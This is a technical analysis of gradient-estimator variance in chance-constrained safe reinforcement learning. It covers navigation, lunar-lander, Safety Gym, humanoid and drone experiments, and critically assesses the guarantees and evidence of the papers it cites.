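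| σ (m/s) | z | Safety probability | R, safe pass scores 1 | R, failure scores −1 | R, b = p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 84.1% | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 97.7% | 297 | 44 | 42 |
| 0.067 | 3 | 99.87% | 50,000 | 745 | 743 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 99.997% | 56 million | 32,000 | 32,000 |

At z = 3, estimating the gradient with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 5 million episodes if the algorithm rewards safety and about 75,000 if it penalises failure.

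R rises in the table because the margin stays fixed while the noise shrinks, so fewer actions come near the limit. The 1/σ in the score does not cause the rise, since σ cancels out of the formula. If the noise and the robot's margin both halved, the variance and the squared gradient would both quadruple, so z would stay at 2 and R at 297.

Penalising failure works better here than rewarding safety. At z = 2, the scores of safe episodes average −0.055/σ, but individual scores are typically about 1/σ in either direction, so they almost cancel when added together. Every failure has a score of at least 2/σ, and the average is 2.37/σ. Because the failures' scores are so similar, most of the remaining noise comes from how many failures a batch happens to contain. Rewarding safety worked better in the steering example, where the safe episodes all had the same score.

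Now let the same θ set the mean velocity for all 20 decisions of a crossing, with only one of them near the table. The other 19 only add noise, as the lamp did. The ratio without a baseline becomes

R = (TΦ(z) − zφ(z)) / φ(z)² − 1

At z = 2, it rises from 297 to about 6,700. If failure is scored −1, it rises only from 44 to 192, because the harmless decisions then add noise only in the 2.3% of episodes that fail.

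Training for safety tends to reduce σ by itself. The derivative of p with respect to log σ is −zφ(z), which is negative whenever the mean is on the safe side of the limit. Less noise then makes the robot safer, so following the gradient reduces σ, which raises both z and R.

### Exact ratios for linear controllers

Han and Yang worked out how R changes during training for a much larger family of controllers. In their basic case, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, s′ = As + Ba. The policy computes the action by multiplying the state by a gain matrix K and adding Gaussian noise. The reward is minus a quadratic function of the state and action, so the controller should bring the state to zero without using too much force. The starting state is Gaussian with standard deviation σ₀.

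For these systems they derived the exact mean and variance of the score-function estimate. In a single step, when σ₀ is much larger than σ, R grows in proportion to σ₀²/σ². The score for a gain is ε/σ times the state, so its square averages about σ₀²/σ². The reward is quadratic in the state, so squaring it contributes a factor of σ₀⁴. Dividing by the squared gradient, which is also about σ₀⁴, leaves σ₀²/σ². Here the gradient does not grow as σ shrinks, so it does not cancel the 1/σ².

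For longer episodes, they stacked all T steps into one large linear step and computed the ratio numerically. The exact expressions are too complicated to give a simple scaling law, but an upper bound contains the same σ₀²/σ².

How the variance of the gradient estimate changes with the horizon T depends on whether the closed loop is stable. The closed loop is the system with its controller attached, and it multiplies the state by F = A + BK at each step. In exact calculations for two-dimensional systems, the variance stayed bounded as T increased when the loop was stable, meaning that disturbances die out. The variance grew roughly polynomially in T when the loop was on the border between stable and unstable. It grew exponentially when the loop was unstable, because the state gets larger at every step and enters both the score and the reward.

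They then tracked R during training on a double integrator, where the state is a position and a velocity and the action sets the acceleration. Episodes had T = 30 steps, and the policy had three parameters, two gains and log σ. Gradient descent with exact gradients converged smoothly. Stochastic gradient descent and Adam, with batches of 1,024 episodes, progressed steadily at first, then oscillated near the optimum, by which point R had risen markedly. Noise only reduces reward in this problem, so the best policy has σ = 0, and R grows without limit as the policy approaches this optimum.

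Training failed more severely on a system with a quadratic term in its dynamics. With T = 6, batches of 64 episodes and a larger learning rate, the policy came close to the optimum and then collapsed. One inaccurate step pushed log σ down, R rose sharply, and the following updates destroyed the policy. A larger batch delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The collapse did not occur with exact gradients, which is good evidence that sampling noise caused it. Han and Yang also proved that when the variance grows at least as fast as 1/σ², an update made close enough to σ = 0 has a positive probability of jumping beyond any fixed distance.

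This noise can also slow training with Adam. *P3* (2026), which analyses a robot-learning method that samples hidden variables as well as actions, describes how gradient noise explodes as the action noise shrinks. Adam's rescaling then makes its steps smaller, and training stalls just when the policy needs fine adjustment.

For neural-network policies, Han and Yang had to estimate R from sampled episodes. They found that it rose towards the optimum on a pendulum and fluctuated with the reward on two simulated walking robots. This evidence is weaker because sampled estimates can miss the trend in R even with ten minutes of simulation per update, as they showed on a system with a known answer.

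In the limit example, the pathwise estimator gives zero for every sample of a step function, so, as Suh and colleagues point out, its measured variance is zero even though the estimate is wrong. The same problem can occur if a steep ramp replaces the step. If the ramp is a tenth of σ wide and z = 2, about one sample in 185 lands on it. A batch of 100 then has a 58% chance of containing no such samples, in which case both the estimated gradient and its measured variance are zero. In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026), Onoda, Parmas and colleagues test for this problem by checking whether the gradients vary too little given how much the outcomes vary. On standard robot-control tasks, however, they found that the problem mattered little and that controlling the variance was enough.

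### From a quadratic reward to a verdict

Han and Yang's exact formulas do not apply to a safety indicator, because they require the reward to be a polynomial in Gaussian variables and G is a step function. But their scaling with σ₀²/σ² still holds for the indicator when the starting state is random, as a small change to the limit example shows.

Suppose the robot reaches the table with a sideways drift s₀, which varies between episodes with standard deviation σ₀, and stays clear if s₀ + a is below c. The safety probability is Φ(Z), where Z is the margin c − θ divided by √(σ₀² + σ²). Now p changes smoothly with θ even when σ is tiny, because the drift already spreads the outcomes. The gradient therefore stays finite while the score keeps growing. For σ₀ much larger than σ and no baseline,

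R ≈ (Φ(Z)/φ(Z)²) · σ₀²/σ²

The next table fixes the safety probability at 97.7%, so Z = 2. Its last column uses a baseline that depends on the drift and equals the exact probability of a safe pass given s₀.

| Spread of the drift | R, b = 0 | R, b = p | R, exact baseline for each s₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 297 | 42 | 42 |
| σ₀ = 10σ | 34,000 | 805 | 210 |
| σ₀ = 100σ | 3.4 million | 76,000 | 2,100 |

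The last column differs from the quadratic case, where Han and Yang found that the estimate stays bounded as σ shrinks once an exact baseline removes the part of the reward that depends only on the state. With a pass-or-fail outcome, R still grows like σ₀/σ. When the drift leaves the robot within about σ of the limit, the outcome is close to a coin toss that no baseline can predict, and the estimator multiplies it by ε/σ. These episodes become rarer as σ shrinks, but only in proportion to σ.

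Their warning about imperfect baselines applies fully here. If the baseline has an error that does not shrink with σ, that error is also multiplied by 1/σ, and R again grows like 1/σ². Suppose the baseline is off by 0.1 for every drift, as often too high as too low. This raises R from 210 to about 560 at σ₀ = 10σ, and from 2,100 to about 36,000 at σ₀ = 100σ. A learned baseline that is good enough early in training can therefore become inadequate as σ shrinks, even if its accuracy doesn't change.

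The results on the horizon only partly carry over. G cannot exceed 1, so an unstable loop cannot inflate it. With b = 0, only safe episodes contribute to the estimate, and in those the state never leaves the safe set. The variance therefore grows at most in proportion to T if the safe set and the policy's sensitivity to its parameters are bounded. The ratio can still grow much faster, because an unstable loop makes long safe episodes rare and can shrink the gradient. Stability also helps less than in the linear case, where the score for a gain shrinks as the state approaches zero. A parameter that shifts the mean by a constant, like θ here, adds ε/σ to the score at every step.

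Han and Yang did not test a policy trained on pass-or-fail verdicts, but all the conditions for a collapse are present. A low σ makes the updates to θ large compared with the noise, and one update may move the mean far past the limit. Almost every episode then fails, and without a baseline the robot gets no signal to move the mean back.

### How much noise to keep

A common way to stop σ from vanishing is to add a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random the policy is. For a Gaussian, the entropy is log σ plus a constant. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, point out that the bonus therefore has a constant positive gradient with respect to log σ and zero gradient with respect to the mean.

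With a quadratic reward, the bonus leads to a specific positive σ, because the reward lost to noise grows with σ² and eventually outweighs the bonus. Han and Yang suggest using their formulas to choose a bonus that keeps R at an acceptable level. They add that a run can still become unstable if noisy updates push σ far below its target.

A safety verdict gives a less reliable balance. In the one-decision example with a fixed margin and no drift, a bonus of weight τ balances the push towards safety when zφ(z) = τ. A weight of 0.108 holds z at 2 and a weight of 0.013 holds it at 3, so τ sets both the failure rate and R. But zφ(z) never exceeds 0.242. A bonus heavier than that makes σ grow indefinitely, because the robot can lose at most one unit of reward by being unsafe. Even a lighter bonus does so once σ is large enough, because more noise then barely reduces safety.

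Real actuators have limits, and a policy with too much noise often issues commands at those limits. He et al. trained a simulated leg with 80 muscles using PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. With the usual entropy bonus, 71% of muscle commands were within 5% of a limit, compared with 30% without a bonus. Computing the bonus from the entropy of the executed commands reduced the figure to 19%, because this bonus also pulls the policy's mean away from the limits.

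Another option is to choose σ by hand. Preiss, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing the Variance of Policy Gradient Estimators for the Linear-Quadratic Regulator*, found that an intermediate noise level gave the lowest variance in linear systems with quadratic costs, because less noise increased the size of the score and more noise increased the cost. When they trained controllers, however, more action noise gave faster learning at every level of environmental noise they tried, so variance alone was a poor predictor of learning speed. A pass-or-fail verdict is bounded, so the upper limit T/σ² keeps falling as σ grows, but more noise also makes the policy less safe during training.

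*Physical policy gradient theorem for in situ stochastic-adjoint training* (2026) reports this tradeoff for a system trained with deliberately added noise. As σ increased, the variance of the gradient estimate fell roughly as 1/σ², but the shift in the measured return caused by the noise grew in proportion to σ². At the chosen noise level, the shift was about 0.01, compared with a return of 0.65.

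The robot can stop using the noise after training. In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues train with noise and then switch it off. They prove that, under certain conditions, this method converges to the best deterministic policy that meets the constraints. Their constraints cap expected costs, so the proof does not directly cover a safety probability.

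In the one-decision example, with σ fixed at 0.1 metres per second, a 95% safety requirement makes the robot keep its mean velocity 0.164 metres per second below the limit. R is then about 18 with the mean as the baseline. Once the noise is turned off, the robot clears the table every time, but it has hit the table in one training pass out of 20 and keeps a wider margin than a noiseless robot needs.

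## A simulated robot and a lunar lander held to 95% safety

In the one-decision example, a 95% requirement simply fixed the robot's margin. A robot that also has a task must balance the requirement against its reward. Chen and colleagues state this as a constrained problem, in which V is the expected total reward of an episode:

maximise V(θ) subject to p(θ) ≥ 1 − δ

They set δ = 0.05 and train a simulated robot and a lunar lander to meet the constraint.

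### A price for safety

Their method, called Safe Primal-Dual, turns the constraint into a price. The policy climbs the gradient of

V(θ) + λ · (p(θ) − (1 − δ))

where the *multiplier* λ is the amount of reward that safety is worth. At λ = 20, one extra percentage point of safety is worth 0.2 units of reward. Nobody knows in advance which λ leads to a policy that is exactly 95% safe, so the algorithm adjusts it after every episode:

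λ ← max(0, λ − η(G − (1 − δ)))

In the robot experiment, the step size η is 0.002, so a safe episode lowers λ by 0.0001 and an unsafe one raises it by 0.0019. One unsafe episode cancels 19 safe ones, so λ stays constant on average when the policy is 95% safe.

Like the gradient estimate, this update depends on a single bit, but it contains no score, so its only noise comes from counting failures. At 95% safety, that noise would move λ by only about 0.2 over 250,000 episodes. But because the step size is small, λ takes about 5,000 episodes to rise by 1 if the policy is 85% safe.

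λ also multiplies the noise in the safety gradient. At λ = 20, the safety part of each policy update has 400 times the variance of the gradient estimate itself.

Chen and colleagues prove that the average safety probability over a long run is at least 1 − δ. The main step uses the fact that each failure raises λ by 19 times as much as a safe episode lowers it, so λ can stay bounded only if no more than about one episode in 20 fails. To show that λ does stay bounded, they assume that the algorithm almost fully re-optimises the policy after each change in λ. In their experiments, the algorithm takes one gradient step instead.

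A training curve that settles at 95% is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the gradient estimates were. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all the policies in a run, so any one of them may be less safe. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises this objection to primal-dual algorithms in general, since they do not guarantee that the constraint holds during training.

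### Replacing the final bit

The first of the two estimators, SPG-REINFORCE (for Safe Policy Gradient), is G·S without a baseline. An episode in which the robot makes 19 good decisions and then clips a table therefore contributes zero to the estimate, just like an episode in which it drives straight into the wall.

The second estimator, SPG-Actor-Critic, gives each action its own weight. Let Cₜ be 1 if every state up to step t was safe, and 0 otherwise. Let Q(sₜ, aₜ) be the probability that all later states will be safe, given the current state and action. The estimate is

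Σₜ Mₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ), with Mₜ = Cₜ · Q(sₜ, aₜ)

Mₜ is the probability that the whole episode will be safe, evaluated just after the robot chooses action aₜ. The score of aₜ is fixed by then, and G averages to Mₜ over everything that can still happen, so replacing G with Mₜ leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as Q is exact. The robot that clips the table at the end now gets credit for each earlier decision, weighted by Mₜ.

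After a failure, Cₜ is 0, so the remaining actions contribute nothing to the gradient estimate. As with the bumper, this adds no bias, because those actions cannot change whether the episode passes.

### Testing the variance theorem

Chen and colleagues support SPG-Actor-Critic with a theorem that the sum of its weights has no more variance than the sum of the weights in SPG-REINFORCE. In SPG-REINFORCE all T weights equal G, so their sum is T·G. In SPG-Actor-Critic the sum is M₀ + M₁ + … + M₍T−1₎.

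The theorem is correct, but neither sum estimates a gradient, because neither includes the scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and call the claim about the gradient "merely an intuition".

With the scores included, replacing G by its conditional average still lowers the variance of each step's term or leaves it unchanged. But the variance of the sum also includes a covariance for every pair of steps, and these can rise or fall. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) makes this point about a related family of estimators and finds no general reason for the covariances to fall.

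The two-action steering policy is a favourable case for the critic. A risky action has weight 0 and every safe action has the same score, 1 − q, so the gradient estimate is the sum of the weights times a constant. With T = 20 and q = 0.99, an exact critic lowers the variance from 0.0060 to 0.0020. At q = 0.8, where only one crossing in 87 is safe, it lowers the noise-to-signal ratio R from 86 to 8.1. The gain is larger at q = 0.8 because most crossings start with several safe actions, which SPG-REINFORCE discards.

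A corridor gives the opposite result. Suppose the robot starts in the middle and makes two decisions, each a step left or right. It hits a wall only if both steps are in the same direction. It steps left with probability q = 0.6 each time, and θ again sets q through the sigmoid.

Every safe episode has one left step, with a score of 0.4, and one right step, with a score of −0.6. SPG-REINFORCE therefore gives −0.2 after each safe episode and 0 after each unsafe one, with a variance of 0.010. An exact critic gives the first action a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, depending on its direction, and the second a weight of 1 or 0. Because the weights differ, the two scores no longer offset each other in the same way, and the variance is almost seven times as high, at 0.068. So the theorem does not extend to the gradient estimate, even with an exact critic. The critic could also increase the variance in other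 tasks where later actions correct earlier ones.

SPG-Actor-Critic also has no baseline, so it still reinforces choices that don't affect safety. Standard actor-critic methods, such as PPO, subtract the safety probability that the critic estimated just before the action, leaving only the change that the action caused. The next table compares these options for the steering policy at q = 0.99, with and without the irrelevant lamp.

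| Weight on each action | Variance, steering | R, steering | Variance, with lamp | R, with lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.0060 | 0.22 | 4.10 | 153 |
| G − p | 0.085 | 3.2 | 0.83 | 31 |
| Exact critic | 0.0020 | 0.076 | 3.73 | 139 |
| Exact critic minus its estimate before the action | 0.118 | 4.4 | 0.155 | 5.8 |

For steering alone, the plain critic is the best of the four, but the best constant baseline is better, with a variance of 0.0006. With the lamp, a perfect critic by itself removes only 9% of the variance. Subtracting the earlier estimate as well lowers R from 139 to 5.8. The changes in the safety probability over an episode add up to G − p, so the lamp's total noise is p(1 − p)/4 however long the episode lasts. Most parameters in a large network resemble the lamp, so the subtraction is likely to matter more there than using the critic in place of the final bit.

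### The bias of a learned critic

A real critic has errors, which are multiplied by the same scores as the true values. If the error is the same for every action in a state, it acts like a baseline and cancels on average. An error that differs between actions biases the gradient, and sampling more episodes does not remove the bias. In the steering example, suppose the critic gives a risky action half the value of a safe one, when the risky action's true value is zero. The expected gradient is then half as long as it should be.

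A larger λ can compensate for that when there is only one parameter. With many parameters, the critic may be accurate near one obstacle and wrong near another, which changes the direction of the update as well as its length.

For the navigation task, Chen and colleagues used a critic with only two trainable numbers, H₁ and H₂:

Q ≈ sigmoid(H₁ · (d − H₂))

Here d is the distance to the nearest obstacle. For a given d, the critic outputs the same value whether the robot has one decision left or 19, and whether it is heading towards the obstacle or past it.

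It also matters whether the distance d is measured before or after the action, which the formula does not specify. If it were measured before, the critic would give every action in a state the same value, and the expected safety gradient would be zero. The robot did learn to avoid the obstacles, so d was presumably measured after the action.

They fitted H₁ and H₂ to the observed outcomes by minimising the squared difference between the prediction and whether the rest of the episode was safe. Many algorithms instead use *bootstrapping*, which trains the critic towards a target that includes its own later predictions. This reduces noise but can preserve errors. In tests on mathematics problems, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) found that training was more stable when the critic learned from the final result. With bootstrapping, the critic soon explained almost all the variance of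 its targets because they were partly its own predictions, but training stayed unstable.

Fitting to final outcomes also has a weakness, because every state before a failure gets the label 0, even though some were much safer than others. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found that critics trained on one pass-or-fail result drift towards similar values for all the states in an episode, and that the drift is stronger when there are more possible states. This can erase the differences that the gradient estimate depends on. *λ-Reachability* (2026) uses a compromise to train a humanoid robot's safety critic, looking ahead a random number of steps before bootstrapping.

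The critic also has to be updated as the policy changes. Each policy update changes the true value of Q, as *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) notes, so a critic fitted to earlier episodes estimates Q for an earlier policy.

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, build a critic for tasks in which an agent must reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. In the simplest version, a state's value is 1 at the goal and 0 in the unsafe region. Elsewhere, it is γ times the expected value of the next state, where γ is a discount factor just below 1. This gives a lower bound on the probability of success, but the critic learns nothing until the agent reaches the goal.

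Their version adds a signal that varies during the episode and still yields a lower bound. The discount makes that bound very loose for long tasks. If γ is 0.99 and the agent always reaches the goal in 200 steps, the bound is about 13% when the true probability is 100%. They correct for this by estimating how much discounting has shrunk the value of successful runs. The corrected number is closer to the true probability, but it is no longer a guaranteed bound.

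### Navigation, landing and Safety Gym

The robot in the navigation experiment moves on a 10-by-10 map with five obstacles. Its reward is minus the squared distance to a goal, and T is 20. The policy adds Gaussian noise to a mean velocity that depends on 441 overlapping bump-shaped functions spread over the map. The noise variance is fixed at 0.5 in each direction, so σ cannot shrink and cause the run to collapse.

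Chen and colleagues trained with each estimator for 250,000 episodes in five independent runs. With both estimators, the return settled at about −2 and safety approached 95%. SPG-Actor-Critic converged faster, and its results varied less between runs.

The multiplier settled at about 20 with SPG-REINFORCE and about 10 with SPG-Actor-Critic. It should be the same for two unbiased estimators that lead to the same policy. The two-number critic may have made the safety gradient about twice as long as it should be, so that half the multiplier had the same effect. The runs may also have found different policies, and the plotted values are averages over time that include the early part of training.

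In the second experiment, a simulated spacecraft must land between two flags while keeping its speed below 0.9 throughout an episode of up to 1,000 steps. The policy is a neural network that chooses whether to fire one of three engines or do nothing. Chen and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested every policy on 200 landings.

| Training method | Average safety probability |
|---|---|
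| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Cumulative constraint | 89.0% |
| SPG-REINFORCE | 93.3% |
| SPG-Actor-Critic | 95.3% |

Only SPG-Actor-Critic met the 95% requirement on average. It also had the smallest spread in safety between runs, and its return was close to that of the unconstrained policy. The two-point gap between the estimators is about 2.7 times the standard error expected from 2,000 test landings per estimator. That calculation leaves out differences between training runs, so the evidence for a real gap is weaker than it looks.

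Even without a constraint, five in six landings were safe. SPG-REINFORCE therefore had plenty of safe episodes to learn from, and the experiment does not show how well either estimator would work if safe landings were rare at the start.

The third experiment uses two navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated environments. Chen and colleagues compared SPG-Actor-Critic to DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions, and to a version of DDPG with a cumulative constraint. They trained each method ten times and evaluated each policy five times.

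| Method | Return, PointGoal1 | Safety (%), PointGoal1 | Return, CarGoal1 | Safety (%), CarGoal1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, no constraint | 14.79 ± 5.15 | 80.59 ± 14.00 | 17.65 ± 2.93 | 79.88 ± 39.94 |
| DDPG, cumulative constraint | 5.63 ± 5.90 | 89.39 ± 14.43 | 7.85 ± 7.42 | 89.38 ± 29.81 |
| SPG-Actor-Critic | 6.76 ± 6.08 | 94.30 ± 5.34 | 14.62 ± 2.32 | 99.06 ± 2.02 |

On PointGoal1, the spreads are too wide to distinguish the two constrained methods. If the spreads are standard deviations over ten runs, the 4.9-point difference in safety is about one standard error, and the difference in return is less than half a standard error.

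The CarGoal1 spreads suggest that whole runs failed. Eight runs at 99.85% and two at zero would give exactly 79.88 ± 39.94, and nine runs at about 99.3% and one at zero would give almost exactly 89.38 ± 29.81. If so, SPG-Actor-Critic's safety advantage over the cumulative constraint is one fewer failed run out of ten. Its return advantage is clearer, at more than two standard errors.

All these spreads measure how much results varied between training runs, not the variance of the gradient estimate. Measuring that variance would require fixing a policy and estimating its gradient many times with each method. Runs can also differ because of their starting weights, how the multiplier changed during training, or the policy they settled on, and a biased critic can give very consistent results. Chen and colleagues present the faster and steadier navigation curves as support for their theorem, but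 this evidence is indirect. The Safety Gym experiment does not compare the two estimators because it does not include SPG-REINFORCE.

### Longer episodes and later tests

In *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Paternain (2024), from the same group, report that in long episodes the high variance of the gradient estimate slows convergence and sometimes prevents a solution. They reduce the variance by giving credit for every short window of safe states. With a window of six states and T = 200, an episode has 196 overlapping windows, and a single unsafe state removes the credit for at most six of them. The gradient estimate is less noisy but biased, because the window version solves a slightly different problem.

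They compared the window with the original whole-episode constraint on six tasks, each with a 95% safety target. They used PPO for five tasks and TD3, another actor-critic algorithm, for the sixth. They kept the one-bit multiplier update in both versions.

| Task | Return, whole episode | Safety, whole episode | Return, window | Safety, window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 3.14 | 61% | 379.93 | 87% |
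| BallCircle | 18.05 | 81% | 142.89 | 84% |
| BallReach | −0.66 | 76% | 1.48 | 80% |
| CarRun | 71.16 | 87% | 230.29 | 88% |
| CarCircle | 26.88 | 96% | 63.69 | 82% |
| CarReach | 0.01 | 97% | 1.69 | 88% |

The window gave a higher return than the whole-episode constraint on every task and higher safety on four, but it never reached 95% safety. The whole-episode constraint reached 95% on two tasks, with little return on either. Chen and Paternain attribute its poor results to gradient variance. That is plausible at T = 200, but they did not measure the variance. PPO and TD3 also use their own critics, so the experiment does not directly test either SPG estimator.

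For a small enough problem, a computer can find a nearly optimal policy without sampling gradients. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) did this with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step on a grid of states. They compared the result with reinforcement learning on a robot that has 15 steps to reach a target in a two-dimensional room. The learning algorithm received its safety reward only at the end of a successful episode, which they warn can make training slow or unstable.

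To get round this, they first trained for safety alone from random starting points, and then adjusted λ using 1,000 episodes per update instead of the one that Chen and colleagues use. With 1,000 episodes, the measured probability has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points at their target of 60% safety. Even so, successful runs took more effort with reinforcement learning than with dynamic programming in three of the four rooms. In one room, the learned policy never used a narrow gap that would have saved effort. Schmid and colleagues suspect that starting from the safest policy left it in a local optimum. Reinforcement learning took 91 to 132 minutes, while dynamic programming took under two minutes for each value of λ. However, the computing time for dynamic programming grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions.

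They also found a problem in the constraint itself that no gradient estimator can fix. If a policy must succeed 60% of the time and failing takes less effort, the optimal policy may fail in the other 40% to save effort. In the simplest room, the optimal policy under the usual formulation used 16.38 units of effort on an average successful run and 0.96 on a failed one, because it mostly stayed near the start in failed runs. Chen and colleagues' formulation has the same loophole because it also counts the reward from unsafe episodes, but a 95% requirement lets only 5% of episodes fail, rather than 40%. Schmid and colleagues close the loophole by counting only the effort used in safe runs.

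In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) return to the score-function estimator, multiplying each episode's score by an indicator of failure. They reduce the noise by updating the previous gradient estimate with new samples, and they restart the estimate at regular intervals. They prove a bound on the number of samples needed to get close to a stationary point, where no small change to the policy helps. They assume that the variance of the gradient samples is bounded and put its size into a constant, so the bound does not give the number of episodes a particular policy needs.

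Their algorithm also checks the finished policy on new episodes instead of relying on an average over the whole run. With a 5% failure limit, a safety margin of 2 percentage points and 95% confidence, the check takes about 18,400 episodes, and the algorithm accepts the policy only if at most 4% of them fail. Otherwise it returns no policy.

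## A humanoid and a drone trained on a smoothed safety cost

The safety indicator provides a training signal only if some episodes are safe and others are not, and a humanoid robot that can't yet stand fails almost every time. Mestres and colleagues proved their results for a broad class of constraints that includes the indicator. But when they trained a humanoid and a small drone, they found that the indicator "tends to stall learning, possibly due to its sparse nature", so they replaced it with a cost at every step.

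### Counting unsafe steps

Let Uₜ be 1 if the robot is in an unsafe state at step t, and 0 otherwise. An episode fails if at least one Uₜ is 1, so 1 − G is never larger than the number of unsafe steps. Averaging over episodes gives the *union bound*:

1 − p ≤ E[U₀ + U₁ + … + U₍T−1₎]

If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, the failure probability is also at most δ. Dividing δ equally among the episode's T steps gives each step a cost of Uₜ − δ/T, and the expected total cost must not exceed zero.

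In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019), Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues introduced this substitution because they saw no straightforward way to optimise the probability that a whole episode is safe. Chen and colleagues later trained with that probability itself.

The steering robot shows why the count helps at the start of training. At q = 0.5, R for the indicator is about a million because safe crossings are rare. The number of risky actions varies around 10 between crossings, so every crossing provides some information. Costs also add up over steps, so the algorithm can drop those that came before an action when estimating that action's contribution to the gradient. If it also subtracts the mean of the remaining costs, R for the gradient of the count is about 0.5.

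The advantage disappears as the policy becomes safe. At q = 0.99, R is 5.3 for the count and 3.2 for the indicator with its mean subtracted.

### The price in conservatism

A long violation counts as many violations. Episodes last 10 seconds in every experiment. The humanoid makes 50 decisions per second, or 500 per episode, so δ = 0.1 allows 0.0002 of its steps to be unsafe. The drone makes 100 per second, or 1,000 per episode, so δ = 0.05 allows 0.00005.

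Suppose the humanoid squats too low for half a second whenever it fails. Each failure then counts as 25 unsafe steps, so the robot may fail in only one episode out of 250, although the original constraint allowed one in ten. Doubling the control rate would halve the permitted failure rate. If every episode ended at its first unsafe step, the count could never exceed 1 and the bound would be exact.

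In the worst case, a failed episode is unsafe at every step. Paternain and colleagues' guarantee that the substitute problem has a solution therefore requires that some policy fail with probability at most δ/T, which for the humanoid is one episode in 5,000.

### Smoothing and discounting the cost

The cost Uₜ − δ/T is the same everywhere inside the safe set, so it gives no warning before a violation. Mestres and colleagues make it rise as the robot approaches the limit:

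- in a safe state, the cost is (δ/T) · (e^(−m) − 1), where m ≥ 0 is a measure of the safety margin;
- in an unsafe state, it is still 1 − δ/T.

A safe step far from the limit gets almost the full allowance of δ/T, and a step at m = 0 gets none of it. The smoothed cost is never lower than the original, so the union bound still holds. It still jumps from 0 to almost 1 at the limit, but the jump doesn't matter here because the score-function estimator never differentiates the cost.

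The drone's margin depends partly on a forecast. The algorithm assumes that the drone and each obstacle keep their current velocities, and calculates the smallest clearance over the next half second. When the arena's edge is far away, a step earns 95% of the allowance if the predicted clearance is 0.5 metres and 45% if it is 0.1 metres. The drone therefore gets feedback on a dangerous course before it reaches the obstacle.

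Mestres and colleagues also discount later costs by γ = 0.99 per step, because this worked better in practice. Discounting weakens the guarantee to a failure probability of at most δκ, where κ is the average of γ^(−t) over the episode. For 500 steps κ is about 30, so δ = 0.1 gives an upper limit of 3, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

The discounted constraint allows some very unsafe policies. A violation at the humanoid's last step has a weight of 0.0066, while the discounted allowance for the whole episode is 0.0199. A robot that stayed far from the limit for 499 steps and then always violated it at the last one would therefore satisfy the constraint but fail every episode. Dividing the allowance by κ restores the guarantee, but the humanoid is then allowed only one unsafe step in about 150,000. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via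 Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) had already described an allowance reduced this way.

This problem affects the training code less than the formula. The code averages costs over short segments from all parts of the episode, so late violations still count.

### A filter on the policy update

Their algorithm, RSGF-RL, first works out the update that PPO would make for the task alone, and then checks whether that update is acceptable for safety. Let C be the expected total safety cost, which must not exceed zero, and let ξ be a proposed direction for changing the policy's parameters. The direction is acceptable if

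αC + ∇C · ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

where α and β are positive constants. The second term is the predicted change in cost, and the third is a safety margin that grows with the size of the update. When C is well below zero, the update may raise the cost somewhat. At C = 0 it may not raise the cost at all, and above zero it must lower it.

Each update then has these steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate C and its gradient.
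2. Calculate PPO's update and use it unchanged if it passes the check.
3. Otherwise, replace it with the closest direction that passes. The acceptable directions form a ball, so a formula gives the closest one.
4. If no direction passes, ignore the task and move along −∇C to reduce the cost.

After a replacement, the code halves the step up to four times if the policy would change too much.

With exact values and a small enough step size h, an acceptable update leaves the cost at or below (1 − αh)C, so a safe policy stays safe and an unsafe one improves. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the first version of the rule, notes that it resembles methods with a multiplier. When the filter replaces the task update, the new direction is still a weighted sum of the task and safety gradients. But the algorithm recalculates the weight each time, while λ in Safe Primal-Dual builds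 up over thousands of episodes.

### What the guarantee would require

With sampled estimates, the guarantee holds only up to an error term. Mestres and colleagues give a formula for how many episodes per update are enough to control the sampling error. For an error of 0.05 and 99% confidence (the earlier example used 0.1 and 95%), with 1,000 parameters and single-episode values no larger than 1, the formula gives about 4,800 episodes for the constraint and 10.3 million for its gradient.

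That confidence level applies to one update. The squatting run had about 6,000 updates, and 99% confidence across all of them would take about 17 million episodes per update. With the per-step cost, the bound requires even more episodes, because the discounted total can reach about 99 instead of 1. The number of episodes needed to estimate C alone grows with the square of that maximum, so it is almost 10,000 times as large.

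The real networks are also much larger. The squatting policy has more than 160,000 weights between its hidden layers. For that many parameters, the formula gives over two billion episodes per update, even with values no larger than 1. Each update actually used 130 to 200 episodes' worth of steps, and the whole squatting run used only about 1.2 million.

The choice of α weakens the guarantee further. For the humanoid, α is 0.00002 and h is 0.5, so the formula guarantees only a 0.001% reduction in an unsafe policy's excess cost per update, or about 6% over the squatting run. The error term also divides the squared gradient error by α. Even with unbiased estimates and a gradient error of 0.05, the formula would allow C to exceed its limit by more than 60. These problems are much smaller for the drone, where α is 0.1.

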